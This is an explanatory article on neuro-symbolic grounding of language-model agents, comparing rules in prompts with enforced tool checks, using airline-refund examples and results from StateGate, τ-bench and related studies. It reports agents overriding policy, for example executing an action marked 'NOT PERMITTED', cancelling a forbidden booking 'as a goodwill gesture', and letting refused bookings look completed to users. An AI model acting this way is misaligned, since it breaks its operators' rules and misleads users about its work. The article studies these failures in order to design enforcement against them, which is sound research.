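# Neuro-symbolic grounding of language-model agents: what it means and whether it helps

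## What does "neuro-symbolic grounding" of an agent mean?

Neuro-symbolic grounding means tying an AI agent to explicit symbols, such as written rules, logical formulas, program code or planning software, so that what it says and does depends on more than a language model's predictions. "Neuro" refers to neural networks, such as language models, which learn statistical patterns from data. "Symbolic" refers to an older tradition in artificial intelligence, in which programs apply fixed rules to explicit statements. Researchers have held workshops on combining the two since the 1990s, and interest has grown quickly since language models became widespread. However, they disagree on which systems count as neuro-symbolic, and "grounding" has several largely unrelated meanings.

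### An agent at work

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. On its own, it only continues the passage it is given, one fragment at a time. The blog Educated Guesswork compares a bare chatbot to a brain in a vat, because text goes in and text comes out but nothing in the world changes. A language model needs additional software to take an action such as refunding a ticket.

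Suppose a passenger tells an airline's customer-service agent that she is ill, cannot fly on Thursday and wants her money back. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, sends the model her message as text, along with the airline's policy (the rules the agent must follow, including those on refunds) and a list of functions the model may request. The model first returns a tool call, a structured request for the harness to look up her booking. The harness queries the airline's database and adds the result to the text. The result shows a basic fare, booked three weeks ago, on a flight that is running on schedule. The model then runs again on the longer text. It may write a message explaining that basic fares are not refundable, or it may make another tool call, this time for a refund. If it requests a refund, the harness can issue it immediately, or it can check the fare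 type first and refuse.

A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop: it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. In *AI agents that use tools*, Varoquaux (2025) distinguishes agents from traditional programs by the fact that the AI sets the order of the steps itself. This suits customer service, because passengers' requests arrive in no fixed form. It also raises a concern, because a model that predicts text well may still issue a refund that breaks the refund rule.

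### What makes a component symbolic

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) gave a strict definition of a symbol system that is still useful. Such a system consists of tokens that explicit rules combine and recombine purely by their shape, and the system as a whole can be systematically interpreted. The rules must also be represented as tokens. A thermostat behaves as though it followed the rule "furnace on below 70 degrees", but it doesn't meet this requirement because the rule isn't represented anywhere inside it.

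By this test, a model that has never refunded a basic fare is in the thermostat's position. Its behaviour fits the policy, but nobody can point to the policy in the network's weights. A line of code that compares the fare type with "basic" and blocks the payment does contain the rule. An auditor can read it, the airline can change it, and the same input gives the same result every time. A symbolic component, then, is a program that works on explicit symbols by fixed rules: a logic solver, a planner, a rule checker, a code interpreter. (Pasting the policy into the prompt makes it explicit as text but leaves the network free to depart from it.)

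Neural networks and logical systems can each make up for the other's weaknesses. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, point out that a neural network computes probabilities over possible outputs, so it may produce one that breaks a constraint. Purely logical systems need an exhaustive formal description of their subject, which almost no application has. For example, no rulebook lists all the ways a passenger might describe being ill. A language model can easily handle those descriptions, while a three-line check can handle the fare.

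Henry Kautz, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, joined the two on a small scale in "Tools Are All You Need", a paper in the workshop proceedings *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI*, edited by Nerode and Liu (2024). He gave GPT-4 a puzzle about three houses, three owners and three pets. The model's step-by-step answer put the dog next door to the cat, which one of the clues forbids. Kautz then told the model that if it wrote the word SOLVE followed by a formula in logical notation, its next input would be the output of a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for a way to make a whole formula true. The model turned the puzzle into 33 constraints. A small wrapper program, in effect a harness, detected the keyword, ran the solver and returned a list of true propositions. The model put these into English, and the resulting answer satisfied every clue.

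GPT-4's slip shows little about current models, but the mechanism and its limits have not changed. The solver is exact only about the formula it receives. The clues in this puzzle leave open which of the two remaining houses belongs to Charles, so there are two solutions. The solver returned one, and nothing in the exchange tested whether there was another. On a puzzle about four ambassadors, the model's formula omitted the unstated assumption that no two of them share a tie colour or any other attribute, and Kautz had to explain this type of puzzle in the prompt before the model translated it correctly. The network still has to translate ordinary language into a formal language, a step called formalisation, and the solver does not correct errors in that translation.

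### Three meanings of "grounding"

Harnad's paper is about the symbol grounding problem, which is how the symbols in a computer can mean something to the computer itself, and not only to the people who read them. He asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more symbols. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually manage it, as cryptologists decipher ancient scripts, by drawing on that language and on experience of the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible for someone learning a first language, and that a purely symbolic mind would be in the same position.

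Harnad aimed the symbol grounding problem at the symbolic programs of his day. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) contrasts him with the philosopher John Searle, whose related Chinese Room argument also targets neural networks. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies the problem to written language in general, treating text as ungrounded in the same way as other symbols.

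Harnad proposed a hybrid remedy, in which a neural network would learn from sensory input which features distinguish a horse from a mule or a donkey. The word "horse" would name the output of that detector, and more complex symbols would be built from such names. The network would therefore ground the symbols. Work on agents mostly does the reverse, with database records or refund rules meant to make a network's output more reliable. Harnad also ruled out adding a self-contained symbolic module to the rest of the system, and a solver behind a tool call is such a module.

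In a looser usage, grounding means tying what an agent says to evidence. An airline agent's quote is grounded in this sense when the fare comes from the booking record and is not just a plausible number. Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021), in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, found that language researchers use the word for any linking of text to data or to something non-textual, such as an image, whereas cognitive scientists use it for how two speakers establish the shared information they need to communicate. *Grounding from an AI and Cognitive Science Lens* (2024) also distinguishes static grounding, which relies on evidence already available, from dynamic grounding, which builds up through interaction. It classes recent work on language-model agents as dynamic.

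Grounding can also mean making an agent follow the rules of its domain, though the literature often uses other words for this. In *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) write of "assurances" that a system meets given requirements, such as never entering an unsafe state. In the airline example, the equivalent requirement is that basic fares are refunded only in the permitted cases. An agent can easily be grounded in evidence without following the rules, or the reverse. It might read the booking correctly and then pay a refund that the policy forbids, or correctly refuse a refund but misquote the departure time.

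Most work on agents aims for one or both of these, for practical reasons. An airline can check a quoted fare against its database and a refund against its policy, whether or not "refund" means anything to the model in Harnad's sense.

Chattopadhyay, Dandekar and Roy (2025) use "grounding" in another sense in *Learning and Reasoning with Model-Grounded Symbolic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, treating ordinary language as the symbols and the model's internal representations as the ground. In their account, "apple" has its meaning because the model's internal vector for it lies near "banana" and far from "office desk". No solver or rule engine is necessary. When the system errs, a judge (typically another language model) writes a critique, which goes into the prompt for later attempts. Harnad would presumably reply that these distances come from how words occur with other words, so words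 are still defined by other words, as in a dictionary. The paper cites philosophers' arguments that such grounding is enough for language models. For someone who runs an agent, the more pressing problem is that the judge's check is itself a prediction. Chattopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect judge could instil incorrect rules.

### Kautz's six types

In 2022 Kautz published a classification of neuro-symbolic systems that much of the field still uses. It sorts them by how they combine neural and symbolic parts.

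| Arrangement | Example |
|---|---|
| Words go in and words come out, with a neural network doing everything in between | A plain language model such as GPT-3 |
| A symbolic program is in charge and calls a neural network | AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, whose search through possible moves calls networks that evaluate positions |
| A neural network turns raw input into symbols, and a separate program reasons about them | A system that extracts objects and relations from a picture, then answers questions by logic |
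| A symbolic program produces the examples on which a neural network trains | A network that learns from equations solved by algebra software |
| Symbolic rules determine the structure of a neural network | Logic Tensor Networks, which build logical formulas into the network |
| Symbolic reasoning takes place inside a neural network | Networks that carry out logics of time and possibility |

A tool-using agent comes closest to the arrangement in which a network produces symbols for a separate reasoner. The network turns the passenger's message into a formal request, which a database or solver then processes. The match is imperfect because the agent's loop sends the result back to the network, which picks the next step. An airline could also use the same model in AlphaGo's arrangement, by writing the whole refund procedure as a conventional program that calls the model only to classify the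 passenger's reason for cancelling. The classification of these arrangements is also broad enough to include a language model with no tools.

### A broad definition and a narrow one

Chiatti and colleagues take a broad view, in which the symbolic component can be any computer program, including one that a language model uses as a tool. Belle and Marcus also count code interpreters inside language-model systems as a neuro-symbolic approach, but they leave open in a footnote whether a Python interpreter counts in exactly the same way as a satisfiability solver. A model using a solver only has to state the problem, whereas a model using Python usually has to write the method for solving it too, and the interpreter will run that method even if it is flawed.

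*Converging Paradigms* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses "symbolic" even more broadly. In its diagram of an agent, the "symbolic sub-system" includes predefined rules, but also chain-of-thought (prompting a model to write out intermediate steps), self-reflection and "other prompting tricks". This makes the word too broad to be useful. Written-out steps are explicit tokens, but no explicit rule determines how one step leads to the next, so they fail the thermostat test.

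The narrow definition belongs to the specialist field. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, call it the "original and stricter interpretation" and the dominant view in the field's own journal and conference: a principled integration of neural learning with logical reasoning. They give it a mathematical form,

$$F_\theta(\varphi)=\int l(\varphi,\omega)\, b_\theta(\varphi,\omega)\, dm(\omega)$$

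Here φ is a logical sentence and ω is an interpretation, a complete assignment of values, such as true or false, to the sentence's symbols. The logic function *l* selects the interpretations that satisfy the sentence. The belief function *b*, usually a neural network with weights θ, assigns a credence to each interpretation. The integral adds up the credence over the selected interpretations, and *m* determines how much each region of them counts.

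Their running example is the sentence "if happy, then coffee or a publication". A network examines a camera image from a mathematics department and outputs a probability for each of the three conditions. Of the eight combinations of true and false, only happy with neither coffee nor a publication makes the sentence false. Suppose the network's probabilities are 0.8 for happy, 0.5 for coffee and 0.1 for a publication, and the three conditions are independent. That combination then has probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the sentence holds with probability 0.64. A training procedure can use that number to correct the network, so that the logic shapes what the network learns.

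De Smet and De Raedt recast 26 existing systems in this form, none of them a tool-calling language-model agent. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) builds on the same definition. A typical agent is far from meeting it, as Kautz's puzzle shows. The solver received one finished formula, with no record of any doubt about the translation, and its answer didn't change the network's weights. Most agents run on a model that someone else has already trained, so the narrow definition must be loosened to apply to them. A reasonable looser version requires the outcome to be determined by a component with formal semantics, in which every expression has a mathematically fixed meaning. A refund that goes through only when a rule checker derives that the policy permits it would qualify, but a search function that the model may consult and then disregard would not.

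The broad view has been gaining support, even among people who framed the strict one. De Smet and De Raedt take their wording of the strict view from Artur d'Avila Garcez and Luis Lamb, who both co-wrote the RAIL paper. RAIL stands for reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning, four scales on which the paper places a system instead of ruling it in or out. Reasoning runs from implicit pattern-matching in a network to formal inference, and assurances run from no stated requirements to networks that meet their requirements by design. Interfacing concerns how readable the representations passed between system and user are. Learning concerns how far knowledge, as well as data, shapes what the system acquires.

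On these scales, a language model gains from tools mainly because part of its work moves to components with explicit semantics, and because running code or tests can filter out bad output. Reliability also depends on how the model selects tools and combines the results of several calls, both of which Chiatti and colleagues describe as often brittle. An early mistake in choosing a tool or reading its output can cause further errors throughout a long task. Many interfaces also require exact syntax. Chiatti and colleagues acknowledge that the scales are so far only qualitative, with no agreed way to measure where a given agent falls.

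What researchers can test depends on the definition they choose. Kautz observed in 2024 that every commercial chat model already used tools, and agents by nature act through tools, so nearly every current agent is neuro-symbolic under the broad definition. That leaves almost no other agents for testing whether neuro-symbolic ones do better, and people can use the label to claim credit for progress that happened anyway. The narrow definition makes the comparison meaningful but covers far fewer systems. Experimenters can avoid both problems by setting the label aside and varying whether a particular symbolic component is present and whether the agent must follow its result.

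## How does putting a rule in the prompt differ from putting it in a tool?

An airline can write the rule "a flight already flown cannot be cancelled" into its agent's instructions, or it can have software check the rule before any cancellation runs. The first is prompt grounding, in which the model receives rules, facts or an ontology (a formal list of the kinds of thing in a domain and the relations allowed between them) as text, which it may or may not follow. The second is tool grounding, in which a symbolic component computes a result or decides whether an action may run. Several common arrangements fall between the two, and some of these use a tool but leave the decision to the model.

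Suppose a passenger flew from Boston to Denver on Monday. On Wednesday he asks the agent to cancel the booking and refund the fare. He says someone at the airport desk promised him this would be fine.

### One rule in six forms

If the rule is only in the prompt, the model has to notice that it applies, work out from the dates that Monday's flight has left, and hold to that conclusion when the passenger insists. It can fail at any of these steps. Researchers often study such failures on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) points out that the benchmark's airline policy contains two warnings that the booking software does not check the cancellation rules.

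Many systems also retrieve records before the model answers. A program might look up a booking and add "Boston–Denver, Monday: flown" to the prompt. The model then no longer has to compare dates, which removes one source of error. But even if the retrieval program is sophisticated, its output is still text in the prompt, and the model decides what to do about it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with simulated procurement projects in which the agent had to carry out each step only once. In one episode, the agent had an accurate checklist showing a step as done. It acknowledged that the step was "already marked DONE" and booked it again. In their airline test, the software listed in each record the actions that the rules currently prohibited, and the agent once went ahead with an action marked "NOT PERMITTED".

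An offered tool is a symbolic component that the model may call or ignore. The airline could provide a function that takes a booking reference and returns whether the agent may cancel the booking. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes a default setting in which the model determines when to use tools and how many to use. The agent can therefore cancel without calling the function, or call it with the wrong booking reference. It can also cancel after the function correctly returns "no", because the result goes back to the model as a string to interpret.

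Developers can change that default by requiring the model to call at least one function, or a particular one. If the harness forces a call to the eligibility function before every cancellation, the agent can't skip it, but it can still enter the wrong reference or ignore the result. Zhang and colleagues tried a stronger version. Their harness blocked a forbidden action and returned the rule and the reason, but ran the action if the agent made the same request again. One simulated passenger cited a colleague's verbal assurance, much like the passenger from Denver. The agent acknowledged that the booking did not meet the policy, then wrote "I will proceed with the cancellation as a goodwill gesture".

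A developer can also restrict the model's output to a grammar. As the model writes, software blocks any continuation that would break a specified format. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* uses this method to guarantee that no required field is missing and that no value falls outside a fixed list. However, a request to cancel Monday's flight can fit the format even though the flight has already flown, because the grammar doesn't check the airline's database. The harness could rebuild the list of valid booking references at every turn and leave out flown flights, so that the model could not name this one. But the code that builds the list would then be applying the rule, and the model could still pick the wrong booking from those that remain.

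An enforced check is a symbolic test that the harness applies to every relevant action, whatever the model decides. When the model requests the cancellation, the harness reads the flight's status, finds "flown" and returns an error without running the request. Ordinary booking software already does this. Booking.com's developer page *Error handling* gives the example of someone trying to cancel a hotel reservation after the check-in date. The system returns the error "order_not_cancellable", as it would for a human clerk, a script or a language model, and the page advises against retrying.

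Even then, the agent can cancel the wrong booking or turn away a passenger who qualifies. It can also misreport what happened. In the procurement test, the agent learned of a refusal only on the next turn, and with the smaller of two open models, 70 of 86 refused bookings looked completed to the user. When the harness reported the refusal in the same turn, no refused bookings looked completed.

### Probabilities and permitted actions

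Let *c* be the text that the model receives and *p(a | c)* the probability that it requests action *a*. Adding a rule *r* to the prompt changes this probability to *p(a | c, r)*. If *a* is cancelling Monday's flight, the airline hopes the rule makes the probability much lower. It usually does, but nothing makes the probability zero, and it can rise again as the conversation continues, for example when the passenger mentions the promise at the desk.

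An enforced check instead changes which requests can take effect. Let *s* be the state of the airline's records, and let *g(a, s)* be a test that returns 1 if the rules permit the action and 0 if they don't. The actions that can run are then

$$A(s)=\{a : g(a,s)=1\}$$

Cancelling Monday's flight is not in this set, so the probability that it runs is zero even if the model requests it every time.

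Small probabilities add up over a long task. Suppose that each action has a 1% chance of breaking some rule, independently of the others. Over 50 actions, the chance of at least one violation is

$$1-0.99^{50}\approx 0.39$$

If enforced checks cover 80% of those violations, the chance per action falls to 0.2%, and the chance over 50 actions is

$$1-0.998^{50}\approx 0.10$$

A better prompt that reduced violations to 0.2% would give the same 10%. But with a prompt the agent might still break any rule, whereas with checks the only remaining violations are of kinds that no check covers. The airline can list those kinds in advance and perhaps send the relevant requests to a person. The risk left by partial coverage also grows as tasks get longer. At 0.2% per action, the chance of at least one violation reaches about 63% over 500 actions.

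The 39% figure assumes that violations are independent, which is a simplification. In another of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the harness blocked calls on 29 turns, and on 22 of them the agent tried again after a call was blocked. If violations cluster like this, fewer than 39% of conversations contain one, but those that do tend to contain several.

The 80% is also only an illustration. *PROBE* (2026) trains and tests agents in a simulated flight-booking system with 20 policies, and fixed tests can decide 16 of them. During training, it used a language model to judge the other four, which concern mentioning premium options, suggesting a round trip, obtaining explicit confirmation and keeping internal pricing private. The 16 that fixed tests can decide happen to be 80% of the rules, but not necessarily 80% of the violations, because an agent might break one of those four more often than all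 the other rules together.

### What the guarantee assumes

The zero probability depends on three assumptions: the test expresses the rule correctly, the flight data are accurate, and every cancellation goes through the test.

Even this rule is hard to formalise correctly. A check can enforce only one reading of a policy, so someone must decide whether the airline can cancel the rest of a return ticket when the passenger has flown only the outbound leg. Zhang and colleagues had a language model compile the τ²-bench airline policy into 16 rules, one of which refused cancellations if the passenger had already flown a segment. They disabled that rule because the benchmark's reference solutions contradicted it.

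Models also make stranger mistakes when they translate policies into rules. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) had a model extract rules from written policies and examined what would happen if software enforced those rules literally. A retail policy required the agent to authenticate customers first. The extracted rule blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never have used any tool. A telecoms policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The extracted rule banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they are appropriate.

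Yu and colleagues found that 37% of the extracted airline rules and 13% of the retail ones had structural defects, which their compiler could detect by comparing each rule with the list of available tools. The reversed payment rule had no such defect, because it named a real tool and a real condition. They caught it by replaying recorded conversations in which an agent without checks had succeeded. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in those conversations.

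*Think Before You Act* (2026) reports a similar problem with model-written checking code for airline tasks. The code wrongly flagged 11.3% of correct database changes at first, and 1.4% after a round of revision. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which enforces security rules on agents' tools, notes that "determinism is not the same as correctness", meaning that a wrong rule gives the same wrong answer every time.

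The second assumption is that the data are true. If the flight's status still reads "scheduled" on Wednesday, the cancellation goes through. If data are missing, the outcome depends on how the programmer writes the rule. "Block the cancellation if the flight has flown" and "allow the cancellation only if the flight has not flown" are equivalent when the records are complete. Yu and colleagues point out that when a fact is missing, the first rule, a prohibition, lets the action through, while the second, a precondition, blocks it. Their compiler therefore favours preconditions for rules about confirmation and authorisation.

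Their checker also takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's claims, so the agent can't authorise its own action by asserting that the passenger has agreed. But users can be wrong or dishonest. The airline rules in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) depend partly on the customer's stated reason for cancelling, so the check can apply the policy correctly and still rely on a false reason, such as an illness the customer doesn't have.

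The third assumption is that the agent cannot bypass the check. Security engineers use the term complete mediation for the principle that a system should check every access. If the agent can also run arbitrary code and has the database password, a check inside the cancellation function protects very little.

An agent can also reach a blocked outcome using only permitted steps. In one τ²-bench task, the passenger's reservation doesn't qualify for cancellation. The reference solution upgrades it to business class, which makes it eligible, and then cancels it. Zhang and colleagues' checks allow each step, as the policy does, so an airline that objected would need a rule about the sequence. Similarly, an agent that can't refund Monday's flight might issue a compensation voucher for the same amount, unless another check covers vouchers.

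### Compiling an ontology into tools

A programmer can easily write a check for flown flights by hand. A scientific database may have far more constraints, such as which records can link to each other, which units are valid and which fields are required. In *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents*, Zhou, Butler and colleagues (2026) have language models write such checks from an ontology.

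They tested the method on 30 papers about making metal–organic polyhedra, cage-like molecules built from metal nodes and organic linkers. The task was to turn each paper into structured records of the synthesis steps, chemicals, measurements and building units.

A model reads the ontology and writes a Python function for creating each kind of record and each link between records. The ontology's formal statements become hard constraints, such as what type of value a function accepts and which records it can connect, and the function checks these at run time. The ontology's comments in ordinary language, such as guidance on what to include, become soft constraints. These go into the tool descriptions and prompts, and the model can still misapply them. The method therefore combines tool grounding and prompt grounding.

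Next, another model-driven agent packages the functions as tools. An extraction agent reads each paper and calls these tools to build the records. It has no other way to create or change a record, so the tools can enforce the hard constraints. If a call breaks a constraint, the tool returns an error with an explanation, and the agent can try again.

In one example from the paper, the agent read the phrase "heated at 120 C for 12 h" and tried to record a temperature of 120 with the unit "C". The tool rejected this and returned the two units the ontology allows, "degree Celsius" and "kelvin". The agent tried again with "degree Celsius", and the tool created the record. If the agent had misread 120 as 210, this check on units would not have caught it.

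Zhou and colleagues compared the output with 6,705 hand-annotated items. The overall F1 score was 0.826. F1 combines precision (the share of recorded items that are correct) and recall (the share of annotated items that the system recorded).

To test what the constraints contributed, they disabled the checks and the feedback to the agent.

| Type of record | F1 with constraint feedback | F1 without it |
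|---|---|---|
| Synthesis steps | 0.843 | 0.572 |
| Reaction chemicals | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| Measurements and other characterisation | 0.788 | 0.788 |
| Building units | 0.771 | 0.768 |

The feedback made a large difference to synthesis steps and almost none elsewhere. This makes sense because steps must have consecutive numbers and complete fields, and the agent often got these wrong without feedback. But the test removed the checks and their explanations together, so it doesn't show which of them helped. It also doesn't show how well the agent would have done with the whole ontology in its prompt.

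A tool that rejects bad records can't make the agent notice a chemical it has overlooked. Every chemical that the system recorded was correct, but it missed 282 of the 675 in the annotations.

Writing the tools and prompts cost \$5.70 in model use, and processing cost about \$3.35 per paper. This is cheap compared with hand-written validation code. The method's main promise is that a team could regenerate the tools whenever its ontology changes, but Zhou and colleagues have not yet tested that, and they have tried only one ontology in one field.

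### StateGate and the rules that can leave the prompt

Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *StateGate*, address omissions, where an agent with long instructions skips a step or claims to have done it. Their method first shortens the prompt by removing repetition, generalising overly specific passages and moving reference material elsewhere. It then moves rules out of the prompt and into enforced checks. A rule has to pass four tests before it can move, and otherwise it stays in the prompt. The flown-flight rule does only moderately well on them:

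| Test | What it asks | Result for the flown-flight rule |
|---|---|---|
| Decidability | Can a program determine whether the agent has met the rule? | Yes, by comparing the request with the flight's status |
| Evidence | Does a lasting record prove it? | Yes, in the airline's database |
| Timing | Does the rule matter across a boundary between stages of the task? | Only if the cancellation counts as a separate stage |
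| Deletion | Can the sentence leave the prompt without losing any of its meaning? | Probably not, because the agent also needs it to explain the refusal |

The deletion test is the most useful of these for customer service. A check can stop the cancellation, but an agent that has never seen the rule may promise a refund before it reaches the check. It is therefore sensible to keep the rule in both the prompt and the tool. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* uses checks but also leaves the full written policy in the prompt, and Yu and colleagues' checker returns the relevant sentence of the policy with each refusal.

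Whether a rule passes the decidability test depends partly on the designer. *PROBE* treats explicit confirmation as a matter of judgement, whereas Yu and colleagues reduce it to a fixed test on the user's messages. In their version, the confirmation expires once the agent acts on it, so a retry needs fresh approval.

When a rule passes all four tests, StateGate records when to check it, what evidence to examine and which kind of check to apply. The four kinds check whether a field has a certain value, the task is at an allowed stage, a count reaches a threshold, or a tool is on the permitted list.

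A program called the orchestrator then runs the task one stage at a time, giving the agent only the instructions and tools for the current stage. When the agent finishes, a second program, the validator, inspects the files on disk and ignores the agent's account of its progress. If something is missing, the orchestrator reruns the stage with a list of the missing items. After a fixed number of retries, it stops and reports failure. Only the orchestrator can write to the file that records the official state. The framework also tests whether each check can fail by tampering with simulated files.

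Huang and colleagues present a proof that compliance with checked rules does not depend on the length of the context. For *m* rules in a prompt of length *C*, they multiply the probabilities *q* that the agent follows each one. For *m* checked rules, they use the probability δ that a single check fails:

$$\varphi_{\text{prompt}}(C)=\prod_{r=1}^{m} q_r(C) \qquad\qquad \varphi_{\text{checked}}=(1-\delta)^m$$

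The result follows almost immediately from assuming that *q* falls towards zero as the context grows and defining δ so that context length doesn't affect it. Compliance is perfect only if δ is zero. If each check fails 1% of the time, compliance across 50 rules is about 60%, because failures compound across rules with unreliable checks as they do with prompts.

Another problem is that the formula equates compliance with successfully completing every required step. The validator can stop the agent from moving on but can't make it do the work, so if the agent never produces the files, the run fails. Zhang and colleagues draw on older work in computer security for the general point that a monitor that can only refuse actions can't force one.

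Huang and colleagues tried StateGate on one security audit, in which the agent had to find a hidden flaw that let users bypass authentication. They compared it with three other arrangements:

| Arrangement | Source files recovered | Files analysed | Time (minutes) | Found the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long prompt | 6 | 6 | 34.7 | No |
| Workflow divided into stages | 0 | 0 | 55.1 | No |
| Same workflow with checks between stages | 25,232 | 19 | 79.8 | No |
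| StateGate | 178 | 178 | 66.5 | Yes |

An enforced check helps only if it tests whether the important work was done. In the workflow with checks between stages, the agent recovered a huge number of files but analysed almost none, and within each stage the system relied on the agent's own report that it had finished the work.

Still, this is weak evidence that StateGate works in general. The paper covers a single task and reports no repeat runs, so chance could explain why only one arrangement found the flaw. StateGate also gives the agent shorter instructions and fewer tools at each stage, which may have helped, and Huang and colleagues have not yet published an ablation, a test that removes one part of the system at a time. They acknowledge that the checks can make an agent open the right file but not understand the code.

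## What comparison would show a real gain?

As with StateGate, a rule checker usually comes with extra text about the rules, error messages and further chances to act. Any of these might help an agent even without symbolic computation, so a fair comparison holds them constant and varies only the symbolic component.

### Four arms

The passenger who wants a refund for a flight he has already taken could serve as a test case. An experimenter could build four versions of the airline's agent, all with the same model, booking tools and spending limit.

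| Arm | What the agent has |
|---|---|
| Bare agent | Booking tools, but no cancellation rules |
| Rules in the prompt | The same tools and the written rules |
| Tool offered | The written rules and an eligibility function that the agent may call |
| Check enforced | All of this, but the harness also runs the eligibility function before every cancellation and blocks any that fail |

Suppose the four arms complete 20, 33, 34 and 35 of 50 tasks. A paper that compared only the bare agent with the enforced check would report a gain of 30 percentage points, although 26 of those points came from telling the agent the rules. Comparing the enforced check with the prompt arm instead rules out the extra information as an explanation for the gain that remains.

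The prompt with the rules is also longer, and its wording can affect the results. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) rewrote a telecoms policy as a step-by-step workflow. Success rose slightly in ordinary conversations, but fell when the agent also had the correct sequence of actions. To control for both length and wording, an experimenter can give the bare agent an equally long but irrelevant text, such as a hotel's rules, and word the policy identically in the other three arms.

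Comparing the offered-tool arm with the prompt arm shows whether an exact answer helps an agent that already has the rules. But calling any function might help because it makes the agent look at the rule again. To control for this, the prompt arm could have a function that returns the text of the relevant rule without a verdict.

The comparison must also include conversations in which the agent never called the tool. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) examined logs from three benchmarks and found that agents were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed when they took explicit steps to verify their work. But agents may verify more often on tasks that are already going well, so this result doesn't show that a verification tool would produce the same gain.

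The last two arms differ only in whether the agent must obey the result. The main rival explanation for a gain is that the agent could have had extra attempts, because each refusal gives it an error message and another try. To control for this, the offered function should return the same message as the enforced check, and every arm should have the same limit on model calls.

Interrupting an agent can help it a lot even when no software tests the rules. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a second language model step in before each action that would change the database. It reminded the agent of the key instructions, or restated the action in plain words and asked the simulated customer to confirm it. With the open model Qwen3-Thinking, the success rate on a set of airline tasks was 58.0% without these safeguards, 68.0% with reminders, 68.7% with confirmations and 78.7% with both.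 To show a real gain, a rule checker that also interrupts the agent should do better than interruptions like these. One way to test this is to compare it with a sham check that interrupts equally often and asks the agent to reread the policy, but doesn't say whether the action follows the rules.

The arms also need to run over the same period, preferably in alternation. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind a service without notice. If the bare agent ran in March and the agent with the enforced check ran in May, the two might have used different models.

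### A simulated customer and a database

Much of the evidence on rule-following agents comes from τ-bench, which the customer-service software company Sierra released in June 2024, and its successor τ²-bench. In each task, a language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The agent has a written policy and a set of tools. In the airline domain, six tools read a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and six others change it.

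When the conversation ends, scoring software compares the database with the one a reference solution would produce. It also checks whether the agent gave the customer any required information. The agent can therefore take any route to the right result, but an unwanted change to the database usually means failure. Cuadron and colleagues found that, with Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, each extra or missing action that changes the database cut the odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for each extra or missing lookup. The scoring method probably explains much of this difference.

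τ-bench has 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. Barres and colleagues added 114 telecoms tasks, in which the simulated customer has tools too, such as a switch for airplane mode on a mock phone. When they let the agent operate the phone itself, success rose by 18 points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini. Many telecoms failures therefore come from the difficulty of guiding a customer, which a rule checker would do little to fix.

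The simulated customer also makes mistakes. Human reviewers found errors in 47 of 100 airline conversations, and in 13 of these the errors were serious enough to prevent the agent from completing the task. These errors affect every arm, but perhaps not equally, since a refused action tends to lengthen the conversation and give the customer more chances to make mistakes.

The choice of domain matters because some of the benchmark's tools already enforce rules. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, counted 32 policy checks in the retail tools and 18 in the airline tools. Retail orders also move to a final status that blocks further changes. A "bare" retail agent is therefore already close to the enforced arm, and the airline domain leaves more for an added check to enforce.

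Scores have risen quickly. In 2025 Barres and colleagues reported that GPT-4.1 completed 56% of airline tasks, 74% of retail tasks and 34% of telecoms tasks. Sierra wrote in 2026 that leading models routinely score above 80% in all three domains, and Stanford AIMS lists the benchmark as saturated on its *tau2-bench* page. An agent that completes 85% of the airline tasks fails only seven or eight of them, so even a perfect checker could add little.

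Harder tasks leave more room for improvement. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, includes a banking domain in which the agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents. The best model at the time, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, completed about 25% of the tasks. It completed only about 40% when it received exactly the documents it needed, so better search alone would still leave many failures.

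### Wrong answer keys

Some benchmark tasks penalise agents for following the policy. In one airline task, a customer complains about a delay but doesn't want to change or cancel the booking. The policy says the agent may offer compensation "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" the reservation, yet the reference solution pays \$150. Cuadron and colleagues treat this as an error in the answer key. Cao considers the clause ambiguous and thinks the key reflects a lenient reading. On two tasks that depend on the clause, three models matched the key in only one of 24 attempts. An agent with a check that enforced the strict reading would fail both tasks every time.

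Cuadron and colleagues estimated that inconsistencies of this kind limited airline scores to about 70% and retail scores to about 92%. They also found that 31 of the 50 airline tasks gave the simulated customer too little detail. For example, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" despite having two on file, when the scoring accepts only one of them. They corrected the answers and expanded the instructions in a version called τ-Bench Verified, then tested SABER on the old and new airline tasks:

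| Model | Original tasks, without and with SABER | Gain (points) | Corrected tasks, without and with SABER | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3%, 62.6% | 17.3 | 78.9%, 82.0% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3%, 63.3% | 14.0 | 58.5%, 78.2% | 19.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3%, 56.0% | 4.7 | 72.1%, 80.3% | 8.2 |

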